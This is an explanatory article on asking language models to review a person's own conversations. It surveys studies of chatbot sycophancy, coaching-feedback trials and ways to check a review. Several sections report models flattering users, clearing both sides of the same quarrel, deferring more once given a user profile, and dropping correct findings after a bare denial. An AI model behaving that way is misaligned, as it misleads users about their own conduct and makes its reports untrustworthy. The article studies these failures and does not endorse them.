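*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four chatbots on 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Each chatbot judged two versions of every quarrel, one from each party's point of view. In one quarrel, a parent went out with colleagues without first making dinner for a 15-year-old, who got angry about it. When the parent asked whether going out was wrong, a chatbot said no, and it gave the same answer when the 15-year-old asked whether getting angry was wrong.

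On DeepSeek's website, the model cleared both parties in 43% of the quarrels. Through the API, which software developers use, it cleared both in 82.3%. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, because the model could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault, and clearing both was right if nobody was at fault. But each person would see only one of the two answers. If a review works the same way, you and Ana could upload the same meeting and each get the answer that the other had been difficult.

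Unusually, DeepSeek's result was worse through the API. Klem and Peters also measured how often the chatbots validated the user, softened deserved criticism or accepted the user's version of events. Across the four chatbots, which included ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, with odds up to 7.56 times as high. Nearly all other studies of sycophancy use APIs, so they may understate the sycophancy someone would get by pasting transcripts into an app.

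### Where the agreement comes from

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two steps. They first train it to imitate sample answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If people like being agreed with, this second step should teach the model to agree. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people heavily. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, attribute the flattery to raters who rewarded cheerful, supportive answers.

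Newer evidence suggests ratings are only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. After the first step, each model's scores on three tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% of their values after the second. On a test using requests for personal advice, for example, one model's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% in the first step and fell to 73.7% in the second.

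Developers choose the sample answers, so on this evidence they are more responsible than the people who rate answers. The raters may still have an indirect influence, because developers often use existing chatbots to write the samples.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of ratings and found only a weak preference for answers that agree with the user. In the collection where this preference was strongest, people preferred the answer that agreed more 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preference was often largest where the user was right.

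One of their exceptions that matters for reviews comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers. In its ratings, the gap grew to 23 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people. "I was right to ignore Ana's email" could be such a claim. In another collection, the gap was slightly negative for these claims, so a model's behaviour here may depend on whose ratings its developer used.

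Training a model to sound kind can also make it more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user stated a false belief. The gap between the warm and original models was widest when the user expressed sadness. People may well ask for a review when they are unhappy about how a conversation went. However, the study tested answers to factual questions, not judgements about the user.

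Germani and Spitale prefer to call models "complacent" rather than "sycophantic", because a model has nothing to gain from flattery. They mean that models tend to go along with whatever a prompt assumes. The word fits reviews well, because a prompt can just as easily assume that the user is wrong as right.

### What the archive adds

Most tests of sycophancy give the model one message from a stranger. In a review, the model's input identifies which speaker is the user and includes weeks or months of that person's opinions, complaints and explanations.

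In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such material with 38 students in the United States. For two weeks, the students asked the study's chatbot their ordinary questions, producing about 34,000 tokens of conversation per person. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from Reddit posts, and readers there had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

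Each model answered without any background, then with a student's chats, then with a memory profile that the researchers had made from those chats.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no background | Change with the chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
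| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

Gemini sided with the user in less than a third of its answers without a profile and in about three-quarters with one. The conflicts were the same each time, and nothing in a student's profile made the behaviour in those conflicts any better.

Oddly, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full chats on three of the models. One likely reason is that the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. Outsiders can't see how commercial chatbots build and use their profiles, so the effect in ChatGPT or Claude could be larger or smaller.

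Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 14 models and 3,298 messages they had written for made-up people. Each message contained a claim, and the researchers recorded in advance whether it deserved agreement, so a model wasn't marked down for agreeing with someone who was right.

Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when a one-paragraph profile of the person asking came directly before the message. The rise averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

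Conversation had a smaller effect, which depended on the subject. After 32,000 tokens of questions and answers about maths, science and coding, inappropriate agreement fell by about 1.5 points. After the same amount of personal conversation, it rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if the conversation was another person's. Jain and colleagues had found that impersonal chats made some models more agreeable, by 15 points in Llama's case. Their chats were about general facts and writing tasks, and they used different models and measures, so it isn't clear why the results conflict. But at least in the larger study, length alone didn't increase inappropriate agreement.

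A personal archive is almost entirely the kind of text that raised agreement. The risk is probably greatest when a chatbot answers from a memory profile, as ChatGPT may if you ask it what your faults are. Giving the model the conversations themselves looks safer. In the larger study, a profile raised agreement only half as much when the person's own conversation came between the profile and the question.

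However, neither study tested a model reviewing past conversations. The models answered questions about something new, with the person's past as background. In a review, the past is the subject and may contain clear evidence against the user. The studies also gave the models little background, since 32,000 tokens covers less than three hours of meetings.

The tone of the request may matter more than the archive. Without any background, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. That 20-point gap is larger than the average effect of a profile, but part of it could come from what the messages were about, because the two groups were not the same messages reworded.

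### When the model has only your version

If the archive consists of chats with an AI, the model has only your account of your quarrels. If you wrote in March that your boss had become distant for no reason, and the chatbot agreed, a model reviewing the chats in December could treat both the complaint and the agreement as evidence about your boss.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested whether models follow the narrator's account when the facts are unclear. They wrote 24 short descriptions of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has been unusually cold in two meetings. Half were in the first person, and half described comparable situations in the third person. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered each one in March 2025. The answers built on the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person cases (36%) and 7 of 36 third-person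 cases (19%).

A difference this large could easily be chance. If the narrator had no effect, the same 20 answers would have followed the narrator's account anyway. Dealing the 72 answers at random into two groups of 36 would put about ten of those 20 in each group on average, but a split at least as uneven as 13 and 7 would turn up about 19% of the time. If the true rates are 36% and 19%, a study would need roughly 110 answers in each group, three times as many, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

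Even the 19% figure makes the finding look stronger than it is. Three models answered each description, and their answers to the same description are likely to be similar, so the 72 answers contain less information than 72 independent ones would. One researcher did all the coding, and the first-person and third-person situations weren't identical. The idea that models favour a first-person narrator is plausible, but this study adds little support for it.

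The study's stronger finding is that the models rarely left a question open. Only 9 of the 72 answers kept the uncertainty and gave no advice that assumed one interpretation. This was a strict standard, but failing it is a real problem in a review. If Ana went quiet after you spoke, she might have been offended, bored or reading an email. A review that picks one of these explanations goes beyond the evidence, even if it doesn't pick the one that suits you.

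### What flattery does to a quarrel

The best evidence on how this affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When forum readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

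The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to.

| Experiment | Willingness to make amends, after flattery | Belief that they were in the right, after flattery |
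|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first version | 28% lower | 62% higher |
| Imagined dispute, second version | 21% lower | 43% higher |
| Real conflict, live chat | 10% lower | 25% higher |

The last row is closest to a review, because people were discussing something they had actually done. The 10% is a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale between people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot and people who had one with a franker chatbot. The flattering chatbot may have put people off apologising, or the franker one may have talked some people into it. The study measured how willing people said they were to apologise, not whether they did.

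People preferred the flattering answers and trusted the model that gave them more, so they are unlikely to notice the problem. Changing the tone from friendly to neutral didn't reduce the effect, nor did telling people that an AI wrote the answer. In one experiment, the effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. A review full of percentages and dated quotations can look more objective than an ordinary chat, so its readers may be easier to sway.

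In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported one possible reason for the effect, which is that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A review can leave these out even if it doesn't praise you. For example, it could list six things you might have said better to Ana without mentioning what the meeting was like for her.

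### Whether the other side's words help

A meeting transcript might make a model fairer to Ana because it contains her words as well as yours, but there appears to be no published test of this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) comes closest.

The researchers wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes. They described the same facts twice for each dispute, once from each party's point of view. The model always received both accounts in full and had to choose a side. The researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side" and which "their side".

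Labelling an account as the user's own multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of siding with it by about 11,000 on average. This figure measures how strongly the model leaned, not how often its verdict changed. GPT-4.1 might have sided against a plainly unreasonable roommate under either label, but a shift of that size would decide an evenly balanced dispute. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of the disputes, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, favoured the user in all 60.

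So a model can favour its user even when it has the other person's full account. A real transcript might reduce this bias, because it can show that someone's account is wrong. Christian and Mazor's two accounts agreed on the facts, so neither could disprove the other. But if you remember Ana refusing to help and the transcript shows her offering twice, the model would have to ignore her words to take your side.

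People who disagree about a meeting usually agree about what was said and argue about what it meant, such as whether Ana's "fine" was grudging. The words don't settle that question, so the label may determine the model's answer. If you spoke more than Ana did, the transcript also contains more of your reasons than hers. Even a fair transcript doesn't correct a loaded question such as "Why does Ana keep undermining me?"

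Christian and Mazor also tried replacing "my side" and "their side" with neutral labels such as "Person D". A model can't favour the user if nothing identifies which person that is, so changing the names can also serve as a check on a review. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that had seen only neutral labels, it accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Some of the bias therefore remained even when the model had an impartial answer to follow.

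### When you dispute a finding

Suppose the model reports that you dismissed Ana's idea on 3 May. You reply that you didn't, and it apologises and withdraws the finding. The finding may have been wrong, or the model may have withdrawn it only because you objected.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how often models switch to a competing answer, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They chose questions on which two models disagreed and presented one model with the other's answer and reasoning. On average, the eight models tested switched 44% of the time when judging the two answers side by side, and 56% of the time when the same answer and reasoning came from a user as a follow-up.

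The models switched answers most often, 84.5% of the time, when the user gave no reasoning and just wrote "The answer should be" followed by the rival answer. They may have treated the sentence as an instruction rather than an argument. People dispute a review in much the same way ("No, I was supporting her idea"), so a model could treat that as an instruction too.

The figures also show that when a model withdraws a finding, this is weak evidence that the finding was wrong. After the flat assertion, the models adopted the rival answer in 93% of cases where their own had been wrong, but also in 76% of cases where it had been right. Suppose a finding is as likely to be right as wrong, and a model responds to your denial at the same rates. If it backs down, the chance that the finding was wrong rises from 50% to only 55%, so the finding may still be true. If it doesn't accept your version,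 the chance that the finding was right rises to 77%, so the finding deserves some attention.

The exact numbers won't carry over to reviews, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and varied widely, and because multiple-choice questions have right answers, which many findings don't. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, treats giving way as part of how models revise their judgements more broadly, and argues that they should sometimes give way.

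The model often has good reason to revise a finding when you object, because you know things that the transcript leaves out. For example, Ana may have asked you before the meeting to keep that item short, and the model should revise its finding if you tell it so. But if you only say "I didn't dismiss her", you haven't added a fact, and the model has no new reason to read the passage from 3 May differently.

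Even when you give the model a reason, its agreement doesn't guarantee that you're right. In Kim and Khashabi's more formal challenges, the models switched to a rival answer 24% of the time when they saw only the answer and 56% of the time when they saw its full reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them switch more often even when it led to a wrong answer. "We were short of time" could excuse almost any interruption, so if the model accepts it, that shows the excuse was plausible but not that the meeting was running late.

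### Criticism to order

Someone who worries about flattery may ask the model to be brutally honest, or to "roast" them by making fun of them. The answer will be harsher, but that doesn't make it more accurate. The model is still giving the kind of answer the person asked for, as it would if they had asked for praise.

A roast can be sycophantic under Li and colleagues' definition, because the model makes its answer harsher to suit the user's request and may make it less truthful as a result. This is especially likely for people who already think badly of themselves, because a harsh review confirms what they believe, for example that they are terrible managers.

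When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased towards the user, it became biased against the user instead. Under that instruction, labelling an account as the user's cut the odds of the model siding with it by a factor of nearly 400. The model still favoured the user when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. The instruction that made it overcorrect asked only for fairness, and asking a model to be brutal goes well beyond that.

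When a model criticizes you harshly, its harshness shows only that you asked for harsh criticism, because the model risks nothing by giving it. Harsh criticism from a friend is worth taking seriously partly because the friend risks an awkward evening, or the friendship, and so probably means it.

The model also has plenty of material to work with. Suppose one person interrupts colleagues 40 times a week and another does so twice, and both ask for a roast. The model can call each of them a bulldozer and quote a real interruption as evidence. Only the counts would show that just one of them has a problem. Anand's group-chat request was a milder version of this, and five of the 12 flaws it produced failed when he later checked the evidence.

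Asking for a plain style is different from asking for harshness. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of their models to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. They changed the style through training rather than a prompt, but the result suggests that a model can be less warm without becoming less accurate. If you ask for plain language, the model can still tell you that you handled a meeting well, but that answer would not satisfy a request to be brutal, even if it were true.

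## Does the advice help people improve?

Advice based on a correct finding may still not help you improve. Suppose a review correctly finds that you start answering Ana's objections before she finishes them, and advises you to ask her a question first. You may already ask her plenty of questions, or she may find being questioned more annoying than being interrupted. Even if the advice is new and right for you, you may forget it by your next meeting.

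Researchers have studied all three problems, but seldom together. Most of the evidence comes from teaching and counselling, where coaches and supervisors reviewed people's conversations long before language models could.

### Advice you already follow

In *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, Wang and Demszky (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, transcript extracts from maths lessons in American elementary schools. They asked it for five ways the teacher could get pupils to explain their reasoning more. Two maths teachers, one with decades of experience as a coach, then rated 36 of the suggestions.

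The raters found most of the suggestions relevant, faithful to the lesson and easy to act on. But 82% of the suggestions recommended something the teacher was already doing in the transcript. Because only 36 were rated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

The prompt may be part of the cause. It told the model that the transcript contained many short answers from pupils, and it asked for five suggestions. The prompts behind /insights also set quotas.

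The 82% is probably an underestimate, because the raters saw only the transcript and couldn't tell whether a teacher might have tried an idea years ago and dropped it. A review of your conversations could also advise you to send an agenda before meetings because no transcript mentions one, even though you already email it the day before.

Familiar advice can still be useful, as it was for the Atomic Object developer, who acted on a problem they already partly knew about. But advice to ask open questions also implies that you don't ask them. If you mistakenly believe that, you could try to fix something you do well.

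The model also read too much into gaps in the recordings. When a pupil's answer was transcribed only as "[inaudible]", it suggested that the pupil might feel "ignored or unimportant". When a list of flavours ended with the same marker, it concluded that the teacher was letting pupils talk over each other. Wang and Demszky noticed this in early tests, so they used only transcripts in which fewer than 10% of pupils' contributions contained the marker. Advice based on noisier recordings could be worse than the advice they tested.

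### What newer models get right and wrong

Heather Hill, who studies teaching at Harvard, and her colleagues tried a newer model, ChatGPT 5.1, on three maths lessons that experts had already rated as weak, middling and strong. *AI-enhanced coaching* (Hill, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did best on the weak lesson. The teacher wanted pupils to draw pie charts, but the task was to work out how many pizzas a class of 17 would need. ChatGPT pointed out this mismatch, as the experts had, and made suggestions close to theirs.

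On the middling lesson, ChatGPT and the experts agreed that the teacher needed a better explanation of how to turn percentages into decimals. ChatGPT suggested a rule, moving the decimal point two places to the left. Hill's team thought it would be better to explain that a percentage and a decimal can describe the same part of a whole.

ChatGPT's advice on the strong lesson was the furthest from the experts'. Pupils had worked in pairs to choose suitable graphs for several sets of data. ChatGPT wrote that the lesson "drifted", apparently during the discussions the experts admired. It criticised the teacher for accepting more than one answer, although some tasks had more than one correct answer, and it recommended step-by-step directions that would have left pupils with less to think about. When Hill had it use her team's rating scheme, its advice improved, but it rated the lesson too harshly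 and still criticised the teacher for accepting multiple answers.

This was an informal trial by one researcher on three lessons, and the model was no longer new by late 2026. Hill also didn't measure how much of the advice was redundant, so her results can't show whether the 82% has fallen. Still, the pattern would make sense if the model was comparing each lesson with a conventional idea of good teaching. Such advice would help someone who falls short of the convention but hold back someone with good reasons to depart from it. A skilled mediator who allows a long silence, for example, might get advice to keep the discussion moving.

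Models may be better at finding a moment worth discussing than at deciding what the person should have done. According to *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the education researcher Lindsay Clare Matsumura described a system that picks out parts of a lesson for a coach to discuss with the teacher. In early tests, more than half of its choices matched those of expert coaches. About a quarter were relevant but came from less useful parts of the lesson.

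### Advice that doesn't fit

Experts can be wrong about what works, so agreement with them isn't the only test of advice. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares models' ratings of lessons with experts' ratings and with how much the pupils went on to learn, and treats the learning as the better standard. Advice about your own conversations also has to suit your aims, which you may not have told the model.

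People who receive advice from a model often have reasons to reject it. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors practised by text with chatbots playing patients. About half could also read a second model's feedback on each of their replies, along with a suggested alternative. Experts had helped to train this second model.

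Most participants (76%) found the feedback helpful, but they didn't accept all of it. The model criticised one counsellor for assuming what a patient felt, though the patient had said it outright. Another counsellor had deliberately asked a vague question, "a trip, like a vacation?", so that the patient could bring up drugs first. A participant who had worked in addiction thought the model's emphasis on empathy was unsafe in a case where children might be at risk. Another pointed out that long, reflective replies may suit a two-hour session but not a ten-minute one.

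Anyone can check in the transcript whether the patient had described a feeling. But only the counsellor knew why the question was vague, and the transcript didn't show how long a real session would last. The conditions also favoured the model, because the whole exchange was in writing and the patient existed only in that conversation, whereas your own archive leaves out far more.

A participant's objection can be wrong too. Several counsellors complained about repeated advice to show more empathy. The repetition may have been tiresome, but empathy declined in the group that practised without feedback. People can defend a bad habit as a deliberate choice, and how confident the person or the model sounds doesn't show which is right.

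The amount of advice matters as well. One counsellor received suggestions on six replies out of seven and concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". In Hill's trial, ChatGPT typically offered five or six suggestions per lesson, which her team thought could overwhelm or confuse a teacher. The one useful suggestion may be hard to pick out from five others.

### Trials that counted one behaviour

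The best evidence that automated feedback can change real conversations comes from randomised trials with teachers. The programs in these trials counted one behaviour and showed the teacher examples of it, whereas a chatbot reviewing a conversation reads the transcript and writes open-ended advice.

One trial involved 1,136 instructors in Code in Place, an online programming course (Education Week, 2023). The program measured how often instructors built on what a student had said. In an example from NCTQ, an American organisation that studies teacher quality, a student says "I added 30 to 70" and the teacher asks where the 70 came from. Each instructor had a private web page showing how often they did this, with examples from their own transcripts and questions to help them set goals.

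The researchers sent a random half of the instructors an email reminding them to look at the feedback. Those instructors built on students' ideas 13% more often than the others. In a similar trial with online tutors, the increase was 10%. There were also signs that students of the instructors who received feedback liked their courses more and were more likely to complete assignments.

Classrooms are a harder setting, because they are noisy and teachers have little spare time. In *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues worked with TeachFX, whose app records and analyses lessons, and randomly assigned 523 of its users in Utah to two groups. They later excluded people who didn't teach maths or science, didn't have their own class or hadn't made suitable recordings, which left 224 teachers. They found no sign that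 the feedback had affected who dropped out.

All the teachers received TeachFX's usual reports, which include how much the teacher talks. One group also got feedback on focusing questions, which ask pupils to explain their thinking ("What do you mean by the angle of the line?"). A weekly email gave the number of focusing questions they had asked, up to three of their best examples and a short explanation of the idea. A program found the questions, but two experienced coaches chose the examples.

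The table gives each result with a 95% confidence interval (a rough measure of its uncertainty), calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the researchers measured | Average without the extra feedback | Change with it | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing questions per hour | 22.6 | +4.6 | +1.2 to +8.0 |
| Times per hour the teacher built on a pupil's idea | 3.8 | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.3 |
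| Times per hour a pupil explained their reasoning | 2.9 | +0.7 | −0.3 to +1.6 |
| Pupils' share of the talking | 16% | +0.1 points | −2.3 to +2.5 points |

Teachers who got the feedback asked about 20% more focusing questions, or roughly one extra every 13 minutes. That is a good result for an email that only 53% to 65% of them opened in a given week. Focusing questions are meant to get pupils to think aloud, but the trial didn't detect any increase in that. There may still have been one, since the result for pupils' reasoning is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about half.

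The increase in questions may also be slightly overstated, because the same program supplied the feedback and measured the result. In testing, it detected only 55% of the focusing questions that human coaches had identified. If teachers learned from the emails to word their questions more like the examples, the program might have detected more of them even if teachers asked no more than before.

The missing effect on pupils is a reason for caution about advice based on patterns in an archive. In the lessons recorded before the feedback began, classes with more focusing questions also had much more pupil reasoning, with a correlation of 0.61. That correlation doesn't show that asking more of these questions would make pupils reason more. Pupils who reason well may also prompt better questions, and a good teacher may encourage both in other ways. Similarly, if you ask more questions in your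 best meetings, it may be because those meetings are already going well, so following a review's advice to ask more may not improve your other meetings.

A human coach can look into why a technique doesn't always work. In a pilot that Hill and colleagues describe, one coach noticed that a teacher's focusing questions didn't always lead pupils to explain themselves, so the coach and teacher went through the transcript to find out why. The count of these questions gave them a place to start, and they worked out the advice together. Malamut, Demszky and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Evidence-Based Instructional Coaching With Automated Feedback on Teacher Discourse*, found that coaches used the counts and examples to probe and challenge what teachers did, though the coaches doubted the accuracy of the transcripts of pupils' speech.

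### Practice with a model as coach

Language models have written open-ended feedback in several experiments, but mostly on practice conversations. In the largest experiment, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people in the United States each held three four-minute text chats with GPT-4o. The model played someone with a problem, such as a job loss or a parent's cancer diagnosis, and the participant tried to be supportive.

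After the first and second chats, some participants received personal feedback from a GPT-4o coach and could ask it questions. Others watched two videos by a human expert, which lasted 92 seconds in total. Some got both, and a control group got neither. The researchers scored each chat for three helpful behaviours, such as acknowledging the person's feelings, and subtracted points for three unhelpful ones, such as giving unsolicited advice.

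The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. "Reliably improved" means a person's score rose more than chance variation between chats would easily explain.

| Training | Effect on overall score | Effect on unwanted advice | Reliably improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | +0.55 | −0.56 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | +0.98 | −0.57 | 21.6% |
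| Both | +1.26 | −0.88 | 26.3% |

An effect of 0.98 is large for a session of about 20 minutes. The average gain was about 2.9 points, where first attempts scored from −11 to 12. Only about a fifth of the coached group reliably improved, but this is compatible with a large average effect because one short chat is a noisy measure of a person, and only a big gain can be distinguished from the noise.

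Other people would probably notice a gain of that size only some of the time. In a follow-up, 150 people compared pairs of chats and chose the more empathic one. Kumar and colleagues fitted a curve to these choices, which gives a 51% chance of preferring the higher-scoring chat when the gap is one point and 65% when it is five. For the average gain of 2.9 points, that implies an observer would prefer the later chat about 58% of the time, though the paper says about two-thirds. People's choices broadly agreed with the model's scores, which matters because GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring.

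The result for the videos raises the most doubt about whether uploading an archive is worthwhile. The videos contained nothing about the individual, yet their overall effect was more than half as large as the coach's, and they reduced unwanted advice just as much. The coach did better on four of the six behaviours, but the experiment can't show that this was because its feedback was personal, because the coach also gave people more to read and answered their questions. A fairer test of personal feedback would compare it with general advice of the same length from the same chatbot.

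Some people worry that taking a model's advice will make them sound like one. A participant in Louie and colleagues' study feared becoming an "off the shelf counselor". In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, coached participants used a full phrase suggested by the coach in only 1.3% of later chats, though about a quarter of the chats reused a short fragment such as "it sounds like". Their replies remained nearly as varied as the control group's. Following the same coach for months could have a larger effect.

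Louie and colleagues' results were more mixed. Among counsellors who practised without feedback, the share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. With feedback it rose by 5.4 points, though chance could explain that rise. Nearly two-thirds of the substantial 15-point gap between the groups comes from the decline in the group without feedback, so the feedback seems to have prevented decline more than it improved empathy.

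The counsellors who got feedback also improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. But they didn't improve significantly more than those who got none, so the feedback may not have been the reason. Both groups cut down on inappropriate suggestions by about the same amount, probably because the simulated patients resisted them. Real people's reactions can teach you the same thing without a review.

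*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 sources, includes one experiment that tested whether the effect of feedback lasts after the feedback stops. Tanana and colleagues randomly assigned 151 people who weren't therapists to practise with a chatbot, with or without feedback. While feedback was available, those who got it used 91% more reflections than those who didn't, and after it stopped they still used 76% more. That is encouraging for one simple skill, but it doesn't show that people became better counsellors.

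Improvement in real sessions is much harder to demonstrate. da Silva and colleagues describe a university clinic where clients' depression and anxiety fell while the clinic used AI to support supervision, but the treatment or the human supervisors could have caused the improvement. They also cite an analysis of supervision in general that found only a small effect on patients' symptoms, which could have been due to chance, so even feedback from experienced people is hard to link to better results for the other person in the conversation.

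### Feeling that you have improved

Your own sense of progress is a poor guide to whether advice has worked. After each chat, Kumar and colleagues asked participants how well they had done. In 87% of cases, participants believed they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the model's scores agreed for only 9%. The larger problem is that the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, so participants mostly couldn't tell their better chats from their worse ones.

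Confidence can rise as performance falls. The counsellors who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, although their empathy declined during the same session. Da Silva and colleagues mention a study in which trainees became less confident after using a chatbot, and point out that this could mean they had begun to appreciate how hard the work is.

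When people say that a review was useful, they may be wrong about how much it changed what they do. A participant who reads a thoughtful criticism learns something about themselves, or believes they have, and finds that satisfying whether or not their next conversation changes.

### What a private review lacks

No published trial appears to have tested open-ended advice on real conversations, which is what a private review gives. The teacher trials used real conversations but gave feedback on only one behaviour, while Kumar's and Louie's experiments gave open-ended feedback on invented conversations.

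In the trials, experts also chose what to improve. Demszky and colleagues picked focusing questions because earlier research had linked them to better learning. Kumar and colleagues based their six behaviours on research into what makes people feel heard, with help from someone who had trained healthcare workers for over 20 years. In a private review, the model usually chooses what to improve from whatever stands out in the archive or, with /insights, partly from a list of the product's own features. It could advise you to stop saying "um" when your real problem is that you never tell people what you have decided.

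Participants also got feedback repeatedly and soon after the conversation. In Utah it came every week. In the practice experiments, people could try the advice within minutes in a similar conversation. Someone who reviews a year of meetings in December gets advice about what they did in March, and may wait weeks for a similar situation. Drobinin, who spent far more effort on a review than most people will, said the review hadn't changed how he talks to people.

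Among the teachers in Utah who kept recording for five weeks, the effect grew with repetition until about the third week and then levelled off. Teachers who recorded for longer seemed to benefit more, but they may have been keener to begin with. Nine of the 13 teachers interviewed said lack of time kept them from using the app as much as they wanted.

Finally, the researchers measured everyone's change in the same way and compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. You have no comparison group. If you ask the same model in June whether you have improved since March, it may check only for the behaviour it recommended, and it may also be biased towards saying yes.

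Without a comparison, ordinary ups and downs can look like progress. Suppose you interrupt people ten times in a typical week, but the count varies from five to fifteen. You are most likely to ask for a review after a bad week, say one with fifteen interruptions. The next week will probably be closer to ten, a drop of about a third, even if you never read the advice.

The same doubt applies to the most promising personal account, by rentierdigital, who believes that opening each session with a three-sentence description has removed most of the misunderstandings with Claude. The advice is sensible and may well have worked, but a newer version of Claude that was better at identifying which project it was working on could have produced the same improvement.

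## How to check a review before acting on it

Suppose you use a model to review the transcripts of 40 project meetings. The review includes a finding that you interrupt colleagues when challenged, a list of 123 interruptions as evidence, and advice to pause before replying. The whole section uses this example, which is invented, as are all its figures.

Cutting Ana off on 3 May is an event, 123 is a count, and "when challenged" describes a pattern in the interruptions. If the review also calls you defensive, that is a trait. The table shows which statements each check tests. In the last column, "tested" means a study has tried something close to the check, usually on other material.

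| Check | What it tests | What it can't detect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for each quotation | Events | Genuine words that don't support the claim | Tested on interviews |
| Read around a random sample of citations | Events | Interruptions the review missed | Tested on a focus group and workplace records |
| Count with code | Counts | Wrong speaker labels | Reasoning |
| Count the times you waited | Patterns | Your reasons | Reasoning |
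| Split the archive in two | Patterns and traits | Errors that affect both halves | Reasoning |
| Mix in a stranger's review | Traits | True findings you don't recognise | Tested with questionnaires and horoscopes |
| Ask people who were there | Events, patterns and traits | What they would rather not tell you | Reasoning |
| Hide or swap the speakers' names | Favouritism | Errors unrelated to who is asking | Tested on written disputes |
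| Ask for the opposite finding | Favouritism and loaded questions | Your reasons | Reasoning |
| Measure one behaviour afterwards | Recommendations | Some other causes of a change | Reasoning |

### Trace each claim to the transcript

It's best to ask the model for the source of every interruption it reports, including the file name, line number and exact words of both speakers. Drobinin's script attached these details automatically, but in a chat you have to request them. If the model can't supply them, it's safer to drop the claim.

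A script can then search the transcripts for each quotation. Chen and Ou did this with quotations from parents, after standardising the characters and removing spaces so that differences in formatting wouldn't count. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's matched. Ignoring punctuation raised both figures to 59.4%. The test used only ten interviews. The instructions didn't require exact wording, so the models may have tidied up what the parents said.

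A quotation may be real even if a search doesn't find it. You can search again ignoring punctuation and capitals, then try a distinctive phrase of four or five words from any quotation that still fails. In the example, three of the 123 quotations don't turn up in any form, so you delete them and keep the other 120.

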